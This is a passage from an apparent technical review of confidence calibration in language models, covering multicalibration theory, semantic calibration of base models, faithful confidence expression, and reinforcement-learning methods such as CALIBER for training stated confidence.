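Multicalibration does not guarantee calibration for a group outside the collection. Suppose the true accuracy in the four-kind example were 0.9 for French medical and English legal questions and 0.5 for the other two. A system that states 0.7 for everything would be calibrated on French, English, medical and legal questions, but its confidence would be off by 0.2 on every question. The algorithm would find nothing to correct unless the collection included a combination such as French medical questions. The collection can't include a group that depends on something the data don't record.

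### Why different predictors can pass the same tests

In that last example, a predictor that states 0.7 for every question passes all the tests, and so does one that states the true accuracies. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe what such predictors have in common. Take a log of questions, answers and outcomes. Make a second log by replacing each outcome with the toss of a weighted coin, which comes up "right" with a probability equal to the system's confidence. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test A in the class outputs "yes" about equally often on both logs:

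|Pr(A outputs yes on a real entry) − Pr(A outputs yes on a simulated entry)| ≤ ε

Suppose a test outputs "yes" when an answer is in the easier of the two groups from before, has a confidence of 0.8 and is right. It outputs "yes" for 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of entries in the real log and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% in the simulated log. The difference of 0.075 is the size of the patch (0.5) times its gap (0.15). Multicalibration keeps every difference of this kind small. Dwork and colleagues prove that the two notions are essentially equivalent for tests that are given the case, the outcome and the prediction, since each class of such tests has a closely related collection of groups.

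An auditor with more access can run stronger tests. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. If the board can query the program, for instance about patients similar to those in the board's files, the program may have to be far more complex to pass. Under a plausible assumption about how hard a counting problem is, in some cases no comparably simple predictor passes, even though the tests are quick to run. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a prediction system instead of only reading its past predictions.

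A predictor can pass the tests and still give the wrong probabilities. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates this with two worlds. In the first, the chance of rain is 1/2 every day. In the second, God chose half the days at random before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay dry on the rest. Nobody could use a record of dates and rain to tell which world they were in. A forecaster who says 50% every day is exactly right in the first world and wrong by 50 percentage points every day in the second, but would look equally good in both.

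Roth and colleagues show that when two predictors pass the same tests but disagree, their disagreement supplies a new test. The cases where they differ substantially are split into two sets, one where predictor 1 is higher and one where predictor 2 is higher. On the larger set, the predictors disagree about the average outcome, so measuring it will prove at least one of them wrong. Shifting that predictor's predictions on the set by the gap between their average and the measured average lowers its squared error, as before. The process repeats until the predictors agree on nearly every case.

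In the example with four kinds of question, the predictor that gives the true accuracies is higher than the flat 0.7 on French medical and English legal questions. Measured accuracy on those questions is 0.9, so the flat prediction has to rise to match. That correction removes 0.02 of its mean squared error of 0.04, and correcting the other two kinds removes the rest. But the process stops when the predictors agree, which can happen before they are right. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day already agree, so the process changes nothing in either of the two worlds. Roth and colleagues suggest spending extra human attention on the few cases where good predictors still disagree, which seems a sensible rule for an overseer too.

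### Which quantities can be calibrated at all?

So far the system has reported the probability of an event, but an overseer might also ask for an expected running time, a median cost or a measure of spread. Calibration extends naturally to any such quantity. The system is calibrated if, for each value v it reports, the quantity computed on the pooled outcomes of all the cases where it reports v equals v.

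Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, show that whether multicalibration makes sense for a quantity depends on whether the quantity is *elicitable*, meaning that some scoring rule rewards reporting it truthfully. For example, suppose a task is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 hours. The mean is 4 and the median is 2. A system penalized by its squared error does best on average by reporting 4, and one penalized by its absolute error does best by reporting 2. Means and medians are therefore elicitable. So are other quantiles, such as the time by which the task has a 90% chance of being done.

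Noarov and Roth prove that, under mild technical conditions, a quantity can be multicalibrated if and only if it is elicitable. One condition is that the quantity doesn't jump when the distribution of outcomes changes slightly. By "can be multicalibrated" they mean mainly that a perfect predictor, one that reports the true value for every input, would pass the test, since it would be odd to require calibration if the true values could fail.

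One direction of the proof shows that if a scoring rule elicits a quantity, the perfect predictor of that quantity is calibrated. Suppose two inputs have different distributions of outcomes but the same true value v. Reporting v gives the best expected score for each input. The expected score on a mixture of the two is a weighted average of their separate scores, so v is also best for the mixture. Only the true value gets the best expected score, so v must be the mixture's true value. Pooling inputs with the same true value therefore leaves that value unchanged, as calibration requires.

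For the other direction, suppose that pooling two distributions with the same value v produces a different value. In a data set with two inputs, one for each distribution, the perfect predictor reports v for both and fails the test. By an earlier theorem that Noarov and Roth draw on, the quantities for which pooling preserves a shared value are, under the conditions, exactly the elicitable ones.

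The probability of an event is the mean of an outcome that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the Brier score elicits it. So multicalibration is possible for every target that is an event, such as a right answer, a valid proof or a harmless response, though each target needs its own labels.

### Why "how uncertain are you?" is a bad question

Calibration fails for variance because even a perfect predictor can be miscalibrated. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two equally common inputs, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. The true variance is 0 for each input, so a perfect predictor reports 0 for both. But the pooled outcomes are half zeros and half ones, so their variance is 0.25 rather than the reported 0.

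A predictor that reports 0.25 for both inputs passes the pooled test but is wrong about each input. Adding groups doesn't fix this. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that if the collection contains each input as its own group, plus the group of both, no report of variance alone can satisfy all three. The single-input groups require a report of 0 for each input, but the group of both requires 0.25.

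Suppose an overseer asks a system how uncertain it is about yes-or-no claims, and the system reports the variance, p(1 − p), where p is its probability that the claim is true. An uncertainty of 0.09 could mean a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. If both are equally common and calibrated, half of the claims at that level are true, and their pooled variance is 0.25. The overseer therefore can't check the reported 0.09 against outcomes, and can't tell from it whether to accept the claim. This problem goes away if p is always at least 0.5, because each level of uncertainty then matches a single probability. That is the case when the system reports on whichever verdict it thinks more likely.

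Jung and colleagues address this by reporting the mean alongside the variance and pooling only cases that agree on both. The variance of a pooled set is the average variance of its members plus the variance of their means, and the second term disappears when all the means are equal. In the counterexample, the reports become (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the two inputs stay separate. This requires more labels. Lu and colleagues show that for linked pairs such as the mean and the mean absolute deviation, the worst-case number of labels grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε³ for the mean alone. For the mean, variance and skewness together, it grows as 1/ε⁵.

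The overseer can often avoid the problem by asking by what time a task has a 90% chance of finishing, or how likely it is to finish within an hour, instead of asking how uncertain the system is about the task's running time. The overseer can check both kinds of answer by counting how many tasks finish in time.

Sometimes a statement of uncertainty is meant to separate randomness in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) from the system's own ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) ties this distinction to a testable property, higher-order calibration. Instead of stating 0.8 for both groups of questions in the earlier example, a system could report that the chance of a right answer is either 0.95 or 0.65, with equal probability. This report is higher-order calibrated if, among the cases that receive it, half have a true chance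 of 0.95 and half have a true chance of 0.65. The total variance of 0.16 then splits into 0.1375 from randomness and 0.0225 from ignorance, and the ignorance part is the grouping loss described earlier.

A single outcome per question can't confirm such a report, for the same reason that no weather record can distinguish the two rain worlds. But a language model can attempt the same question repeatedly, and those attempts can confirm the report. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Critics argue that popular methods miss a bias that nobody can compute in practice. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that the estimates can still be trustworthy locally if the model meets a condition stronger than ordinary calibration.

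### Swap multicalibration

With approximate multicalibration, small errors can add up in a way that the usual measure misses. Suppose half the questions are medical and half legal, and that in each half the system gives a confidence of 0.3 to half the questions and 0.8 to the rest. The medical questions are off by 0.2 at 0.8 only, and the legal questions are off by 0.2 at 0.3 only. Each of these two miscalibrated sets holds a quarter of all questions, so each contributes 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Ordinary multicalibration error is the largest total for any one group across all levels, which is 0.05. *Swap* multicalibration error takes the worst group at each level separately and adds the results, which gives 0.10. If either error is zero, so is the other.

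*Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends this stronger requirement from means to every elicitable quantity. Its algorithm also works when cases arrive one at a time, even if an adversary chooses them. Over T cases, the algorithm's total squared error grows roughly as T^(1/3), while Noarov and Roth's earlier method had a bound of about √T for ordinary multicalibration. For a million cases, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 compared with 1,000. The earlier method also had to search through every group, whereas the new one uses a learning algorithm to look for groups with errors. The result doesn't cover variance alone, which isn't elicitable.

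Swap multicalibration is stronger than ordinary multicalibration and can take more labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that it takes about d/ε³ labels in the worst case, where d measures how rich the collection of groups is. With unlimited computing time, 1/ε³ + d/ε² labels are enough for ordinary multicalibration. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, these formulas give 100,000 labels for swap multicalibration and 11,000 for ordinary multicalibration.

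Swap multicalibration is easier to check than ordinary multicalibration when someone else trained the predictor. To estimate swap error, Okoroafor's method searches for the worst group twice at each confidence level, once for overconfidence and once for underconfidence, so 20 levels take 40 searches. Ordinary error requires using the same group at all levels, and the predictor may be overconfident about that group at some levels and underconfident at others. To estimate this error closely, Okoroafor's method tries every pattern of overconfidence and underconfidence, which takes about a million searches for 20 levels. He also proves that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient method can estimate ordinary error accurately for every collection of groups, and the exceptions include some collections for which learning a multicalibrated predictor is feasible. These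 difficulties matter only when there are too many groups to list, since an overseer with 50 groups can compute the error of each one.

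## Is the number about the model's words, its meaning or its own belief?

Multicalibration theory takes the confidence numbers as given. A language model can supply several for the same answer, and they may differ a lot.

The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could name the capital of France by writing "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these wordings have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 goes to other cities. The model's confidence in its most likely wording is then 0.4, but its confidence in the meaning is 0.9, the sum of the three.

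Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain many tokens, so researchers often take the T-th root of a T-token answer's probability. If the three wordings have one, three and six tokens, their scores become 0.40, 0.67 and 0.76. The longest wording now scores highest, although all three mean the same thing. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the whole answer is a single token, such as "B".

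Researchers estimate a model's confidence in a meaning by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. They can also ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is more generated tokens and need not match the other signals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the signals are not interchangeable, and that users and other programs usually see only the text. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, examined a Llama model that had learned to state its confidence. It gave different numbers to answers that meant the same thing, and the numbers didn't track how often its answers agreed.

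Researchers use "internal confidence" for how sure a model is, regardless of the confidence it states. They can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from token probabilities, activity inside the network or repeated answers. Both internal and stated confidence are separate from whether the answer is true, since a model could give the same wrong answer every time and state 99% confidence in it.

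### Sorting answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration about meaning with a *collapsing function*, B, which sorts every possible answer into a class. For the capital of France, B would put all three wordings above into the class "Paris". The model's confidence in a class k is the total probability of the wordings in it:

π(k) = sum of p(z | x) over all answers z with B(x, z) = k

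The model's semantic confidence on a question is the share of its answers that fall in the largest class. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where that share is p, the most common answer is right a fraction p of the time. Changing B, the function that sorts answers into classes, gives a different kind of calibration. For example, sorting answers by language would test whether the model's probability of answering in French is accurate.

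The target here is whether the model's most common answer is right, but a user usually gets just one answer. Suppose a calibrated model's largest class has a share of 0.7 on each of a set of questions. That class is right for 70% of the questions, and a single random answer falls in it 70% of the time, so the user gets a right answer from it 49% of the time. Other answers can be right only on the remaining 30% of questions, and they come up 30% of the time, so they add at most 9%. The user's answer therefore has only a 49% to 58% chance of being right. To rely on the 0.7, an overseer would have to sample repeatedly and use the most common answer.

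### Why predicting text could produce calibrated meanings

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*. The training objective doesn't refer to meanings or confidence, so it isn't obvious why a base model should be semantically calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model would leave an easy improvement unused. The training loss on an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually appeared. Consider a model that is right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 0.7. It could multiply the probability of every wording of its most common answer by 0.6/0.7, and that of every other answer by 0.4/0.3. Its semantic confidence would fall to 0.6, and its average loss on these questions would change by

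−0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ −0.023

The general argument is just as short. Let p be the semantic confidence and a the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by e^τ, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Up to a constant, the average loss is

L(τ) = ln(1 − p + p × e^τ) − a × τ

The slope at τ = 0 is p − a. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a small negative τ lowers the loss. If p = a, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no value of τ lowers the loss. So a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, at any level of confidence, reduces its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for every collapsing function.

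They assume, rather than prove, that a well-trained base model has already made any improvement that is easy for it to learn. This assumption has only partial theoretical support. If it holds, training finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn, so the next question is when that is the case.

This adjustment is difficult because the model has to make it token by token. To answer "Paris" less often, the model must change the probability of its first token by an amount that depends on how likely that token is to lead to "Paris". It therefore needs to predict, at each point in its answer, which meaning it will end up with. Nakkiran and colleagues show that a model with these predictions can make the adjustment with a small extra calculation, without determining whether the answer is right.

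The argument also depends on the test questions resembling the training text. If people often write a particular falsehood, a model can reduce its loss by repeating it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Three predictions and their tests

The theory predicts that base models will be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn rewards instead of predicting text, or with chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model works through a problem before answering. On a hard problem, the model can't predict its final answer before it has done the work, which is also why the work helps.

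Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought. Each model answered each question 50 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning, using simple text matching or a second language model, and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

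Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Qwen3-8B shows the overall pattern on OpenMathInstruct-2:

| Calibration error of Qwen3-8B | Word or phrase | Sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
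| Instruction-tuned model | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |

Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. An error of 0.947 means the tuned model gave the same short answer nearly every time and was nearly always wrong. The answer format may partly explain that figure, because Qwen models sometimes wrote out their working even when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded those responses.

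A comparison of three related Mistral models gives better evidence about the cause. The first is a base model, the second had further training on example conversations, and the third had both that training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the responses people prefer. Training on example conversations used the same kind of loss as ordinary text prediction, and the second model stayed fairly well calibrated. The DPO model was much worse calibrated. This suggests that changing the training objective worsens calibration, rather than instruction tuning itself, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

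Chain of thought made the base models underconfident in mathematics. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often accounted for well below 100% of attempts because many attempts went wrong in different ways. But for the tuned Qwen3-8B, calibration error was much lower with chain of thought than without it. The theory doesn't rule this out, since it only explains when to expect calibration.

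The researchers also tested the mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's GSM8K answers from the question alone. A model was usually well calibrated when its add-on predicted its answers well, but poorly calibrated when the add-on did badly, which happened mostly on chain-of-thought answers. This check needs no answer key, so someone could use it to look for likely miscalibration before paying for labels.

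Nearly all the assistants people use have had further training after the base stage, and many reason at length, so an overseer can't count on this natural calibration. Agreement between answers may still be a better signal than token probabilities, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) concludes from a benchmark of 685,000 long-form answers to scientific questions from up to 20 models.

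### Does the model sound as sure as it is?

Faithful confidence is stated confidence that matches the model's internal confidence. It matters for reasoning models because users may read a long chain of thought as evidence of care. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score each step s of the reasoning by

F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|

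D is the step's decisiveness, or how sure its wording sounds, from 0 to 1. C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence in the step. A step with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an estimated internal confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated decisiveness, and its ratings of short texts correlated at 0.88 with human ratings.

Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways. The first measures how strongly the model's token probabilities concentrate on a few candidates. The second combines token probabilities with hidden states (the network's internal activity) and carries forward uncertainty about earlier steps. The third, resampling, returns to the point just before a step, has the model continue ten times, and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step.

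The study covered seven models and five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law and general reasoning. The results for two of the models on Humanity's Last Exam show why the choice of estimator matters:

| Model | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Internal: token probabilities | Internal: hidden states | Internal: resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.063 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
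| QwQ-32B | 0.112 | 0.545 | 0.607 | 0.820 | 0.700 |

QwQ-32B's wording roughly matches its confidence as estimated from token probabilities, but is far too hesitant compared with the estimate from its hidden states. Across the study, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-based estimate for whole chains of thought, but only 0.10 with the resampling estimate. If the estimators measure different things, a model may have no single internal confidence for its words to match, and anyone who calls a model "faithful" needs to name the estimator.

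On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1-8B sounded about as sure as all three estimates suggested, yet it got only 6% of the answers right. The difference between its decisiveness (0.68) and its accuracy (0.06) isn't itself a calibration error, because decisiveness here describes the steps, many of which may be sound even when the final answer is wrong. But accuracy fell from 63% on competition mathematics to 6% on Humanity's Last Exam, while the token-based faithfulness score barely changed, from 0.788 to 0.785.

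Training on reasoning made models sound less sure without lowering their internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had trained on long chains of thought. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its internal confidence, estimated from hidden states, rose slightly from 0.91 to 0.93. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The reasoning versions wrote more hesitation and self-correction, so an overseer who took phrases like "wait, let me check" as signs of doubt would often be wrong. Prompts asking for faithful expressions of confidence raised accuracy but hardly changed faithfulness.

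Faithfulness can also improve when a model sounds more confident. Qwen3-8B had a faithfulness score of 0.55 on Humanity's Last Exam by the token-based estimate, because its wording was much more hesitant than its token probabilities implied. A version of the same base model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.79. Its wording was more decisive and its internal confidence was lower, so the two were closer.

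### Faithful and wrong, or accurate and unfaithful

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to each in 95% of repeated attempts. Its most common answer is right for 60 of the questions. If it states 95% confidence each time, it reports its internal confidence perfectly but is overconfident by 35 points. If it states 60% each time, it is calibrated, but its faithfulness score is 1 − |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.65.

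An overseer who only wants to know how many of these answers are likely to be right should prefer the 60%. But if the model states 60% by default, its confidence, like System A's, gives no warning when the questions get harder. The 95% is no better as a warning, because the internal signal is wrong.

Faithfulness is most useful when the internal confidence is already accurate. If the stated confidence depends only on the internal confidence, then

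ECE of stated confidence ≤ ECE of internal confidence + average gap between the two

If a model has an internal error of 0.02, about what the base Qwen3-8B achieved with short answers, and the average gap between its internal and stated confidence is 0.05, its stated error would be at most 0.07. If the internal error is 0.5, the stated error would also be 0.5 even if the model reported its internal confidence perfectly faithfully.

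### Training towards agreement

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a model could state in one response how much its answers vary. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) trains models to do this without using correct answers as the target. The method samples 20 responses to each question and compares them in pairs. It scores two responses as similar if their content is close, and reduces the score by a fifth if their final answers differ. It then computes an entropy between 0 and 1 from these scores, which is higher when the responses are more spread out, and trains the model to state an uncertainty close to that value. The training applies only to the stated uncertainty, not to the answer.

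On 100 test problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the reported ECE of a small Qwen model fell from 0.546 to 0.024, and its Brier score from 0.359 to 0.020. These scores seem to measure how closely the stated uncertainty matches the entropy target, not how often the answers are right. One variant of the method produced a model that stated zero uncertainty on every problem and was wrong on at least a third of them. Its Brier score for correctness would have to be above 0.33, but the paper reports 0.083.

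The method does help sort answers by correctness. On TriviaQA, 65% of the answers in the more confident half were right, compared with 44% when the researchers asked the untrained model for its uncertainty. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct, but it doesn't give the probability that it is. Shi and colleagues note that a model may be "stable but wrong", and they present the method as a complement to calibration against correct answers.

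Yu and colleagues respond to this problem by changing the answers instead of the stated confidence. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward, samples eight answers to a training question and checks each against the answer key. A right answer receives an agreement reward equal to the share of the other seven that agree with it, while a wrong answer receives the share that disagree with it. This is meant to make right answers agree with one another and wrong answers differ, so that agreement becomes evidence of correctness.

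The agreement reward isn't enough by itself. If six of the eight answers repeat one mistake and the other two are right, each wrong answer earns 2/7 and each right answer only 1/7. When Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on this reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, fell to about 3%. Rewarding correctness alone gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the answers agree, so the model can settle on one confident mistake. The full method adds the two rewards together.

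| Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.705 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.308 | 0.257 | 0.809 |
| Both rewards | 0.270 | 0.098 | 0.913 |

The combined reward reduced accuracy somewhat but greatly improved calibration. Its target also differs from the one in Nakkiran and colleagues' study. Yu and colleagues compute confidence as e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the classes of meaning, and compare it with the accuracy of all the sampled answers, not just the most common one. If 70% of the answers agree and the other 30% share a different meaning, the confidence is 0.54, not 0.70. This is sensible for a user who receives one random answer, because in the earlier calculation such an answer had a chance of between 0.49 and 0.58 of being right.

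The gains carried over only partly to other questions. On MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions, the ECE of a Mistral model fell from 0.301 to 0.251, which is still a large error. Once the model is in use, there is no answer key to check the samples against, so if all 16 sampled answers repeat the same error, the method assigns that error a confidence of 1.

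## Should confidence describe the question, this answer or the whole task?

Agreement among repeated answers shows how a model does on a question. But a user reading one answer wants to know whether that answer is right, and a manager who gives a model a day of programming wants to know about the whole job. The probability that a model will answer a question correctly is different from the probability that an answer it has already given is correct.

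### The consistency rule

Recall that confidence before an attempt should match P(c = 1 | x), the chance of a right answer to question x, while confidence afterwards should match P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), which also takes in the working and the answer. The two are linked. Among attempts with an after-confidence of 0.5, half succeed, among those with 0.9, nine in ten do, and so on. The average after-confidence is therefore the share of attempts that succeed, which is what the before-confidence should be:

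average of "after" over attempts = before

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds six times. Before an attempt, its confidence should be 0.75. In four of the attempts, it confirms its result by a second method, and all four are right. In the other four it finds no way to check, and two are right. Its confidence afterwards should be 1 for the first four and 0.5 for the rest. A model that recognized every mistake would state 1 six times and 0 twice, while one that learned nothing from its working would state 0.75 every time. Confidence averages 0.75 in all three cases, but the expected Brier score is 0 for the model that recognizes every mistake, 0.125 for the one that can sometimes check, and 0.1875 for the one that learns nothing.

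The rule also requires the total rise in confidence to equal the total fall. In the example, confidence rises from 0.75 to an average of 0.83 on the six right answers and falls to an average of 0.5 on the two wrong ones. These changes balance, since 6 × 0.083 = 2 × 0.25. If wrong answers are rare, confidence has to fall a lot on each of them to balance small rises on the others.

An overseer can check without an answer key whether a system's confidence before its attempts matches its average confidence afterwards. If the system states 75% before and averages 85% after, at least one of the two numbers is miscalibrated. But passing this check doesn't show that the system is calibrated. A system that always states 95% passes even if half its answers are wrong.

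### Which target to train against

Several recent methods use reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence. The model makes a group of attempts at each question, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training rewards confidence that is close to a target. The target can be the attempt's own outcome (1 or 0) or the group's success rate, which in the example is 0.75 for all eight attempts.

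*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLCR, in which a model states its confidence after answering and that confidence is scored against whether the particular answer was correct. The reward is c − (p − c)², where p is the stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer has probability q of being correct, the expected reward is highest when p = q, where it equals q − q(1 − q) = q². The model is therefore rewarded both for stating accurate confidence and for being right more often.

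COREA (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*) also asks for confidence after the answer, but uses the group rate. When the small model's confidence is low, it passes the question to a larger one. This cut costs by 7% to 22% and kept accuracy within two points of the larger model's.

CoCA, the method in *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to state its confidence before it answers, and scores that number against the share of its sampled answers to the question that are correct. The model states its confidence within about ten tokens, early enough to send the question elsewhere before generating an answer. Training on mathematics alone lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual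 questions. The information does seem to be available that early, since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier can predict success from a model's internal activity before it writes anything.

DCPO, from Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, asks afterwards and uses a mixture of the two targets.

A squared-error reward is highest, on average, when the stated number equals the target's expected value given what the model has seen so far. Before an attempt, the outcome of that attempt and the success rate over a group of attempts have the same expected value, so either could be the target in principle, but the group rate is less noisy. Ma and colleagues show that averaging over G attempts divides the variance by G. At a success rate of 0.75, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the average of 32 outcomes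 has one of about 0.08.

The choice of training target matters when the model states its confidence after an attempt. In the example, training on individual outcomes leads the model to state 1 for the four confirmed answers and 0.5 for the other four. Training on the group rate leads it to state 0.75 for all eight, which is still calibrated but doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Training on an equal mixture of the two leads it to state 0.875 for the confirmed answers, which is too low, and 0.625 for the others, which is too high.

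### CALIBER

CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues at Cohere Labs, asks both times and gives each number the target that fits it. With s for the group's success rate and f = 1 if the response follows the required format, an attempt's reward is

R = c + f + [1 − (p_before − s)²] + [1 − (p_after − c)²]

Suppose s is 0.75 and the model states 0.7 and then 0.9. A right answer earns 1 + 1 + 0.9975 + 0.99, or about 3.99, and a wrong one earns 0 + 1 + 0.9975 + 0.19, or about 2.19. Without the first term, the model could earn the full reward for its second number by writing wrong answers and giving them zero confidence.

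The first number was hard to train. This kind of reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same question, which all share the target s. If the model states nearly the same first number every time, the comparison gives no useful training signal. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together, the model ended up using only a handful of values for the first number. They therefore trained it alone at the start, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model and for 100 steps with a 30B model.

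They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of the earlier methods, using the same starting models, algorithm and 30,000 mathematics problems. The "lite" versions omit features such as giving the answer and the confidence number separate rewards, as DCPO and CoCA do. The comparison therefore tests timing and target, not the published methods at full strength. These are the results on 1,000 held-out problems, with CALIBER scored on its second number:

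| Method | Asks | Target | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | after | individual outcome | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | after | group rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| CoCA-lite | before | group rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| DCPO-lite | after | equal mixture | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | both | one for each | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

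For the 7B model, CALIBER's ECE is 52.5% lower than DCPO-lite's, the best result among methods with a single confidence number. CALIBER's accuracy is 78.0%, compared with 78.9% after training for correctness alone. For the 30B model, the differences in ECE are small, and CoCA-lite nearly ties for the lowest even though its AUROC is close to chance, much like System A. All these scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose which checkpoint of each method to report using the same 1,000 problems they scored it on.

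They also swapped the targets, training the second number on the group rate and the first on the individual outcome. On the 7B model's mathematics problems, the swap gave a slightly better ECE (0.024) and a slightly worse AUROC (0.790). This fits the argument above, since a model that states the group rate for every answer is calibrated but is worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. But on unfamiliar questions, matched targets gave a lower ECE in all six comparisons. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 30B model's ECE was 0.025 with matched targets and 0.143 with swapped ones.

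CALIBER also had a lower ECE than every single-number method in five of six tests on unfamiliar questions. The exception was the 30B model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where CALIBER's ECE was 0.399 and DCPO-lite's was 0.374. With the 7B model, CALIBER's ECE on SimpleQA was lower than the other methods' but still poor, at 0.296.

The 7B model's confidence generally became more informative as it worked through a problem. One problem said that 196 people had caught flu after two rounds of infection and asked how many people each person infected per round. The model began at 80% confidence, set up the wrong equation, found no whole-number solution, guessed 14 and dropped to 30%. Across all the mathematics problems, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by 8.1 when it was wrong. Across the three other problem sets, the average rise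 was 5.0 points and the average fall was 3.6, although on GPQA its confidence also fell when the answer was right.

Finlay and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting these averages by accuracy gives an overall average for each number, which makes it possible to check the consistency rule:

| | 7B: before | 7B: after | 7B: accuracy | 30B: before | 30B: after | 30B: accuracy |
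|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GPQA | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| SimpleQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The 7B model nearly satisfies the rule on mathematics, but the 30B model breaks it everywhere, because its first number stays near 90% whether it then gets 82% of the answers right or 5%. Its good results come from the second number, the only one scored in the main comparison. The first number would give an overseer almost no help in deciding which questions to give this model.

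### Why stated confidence gets stuck

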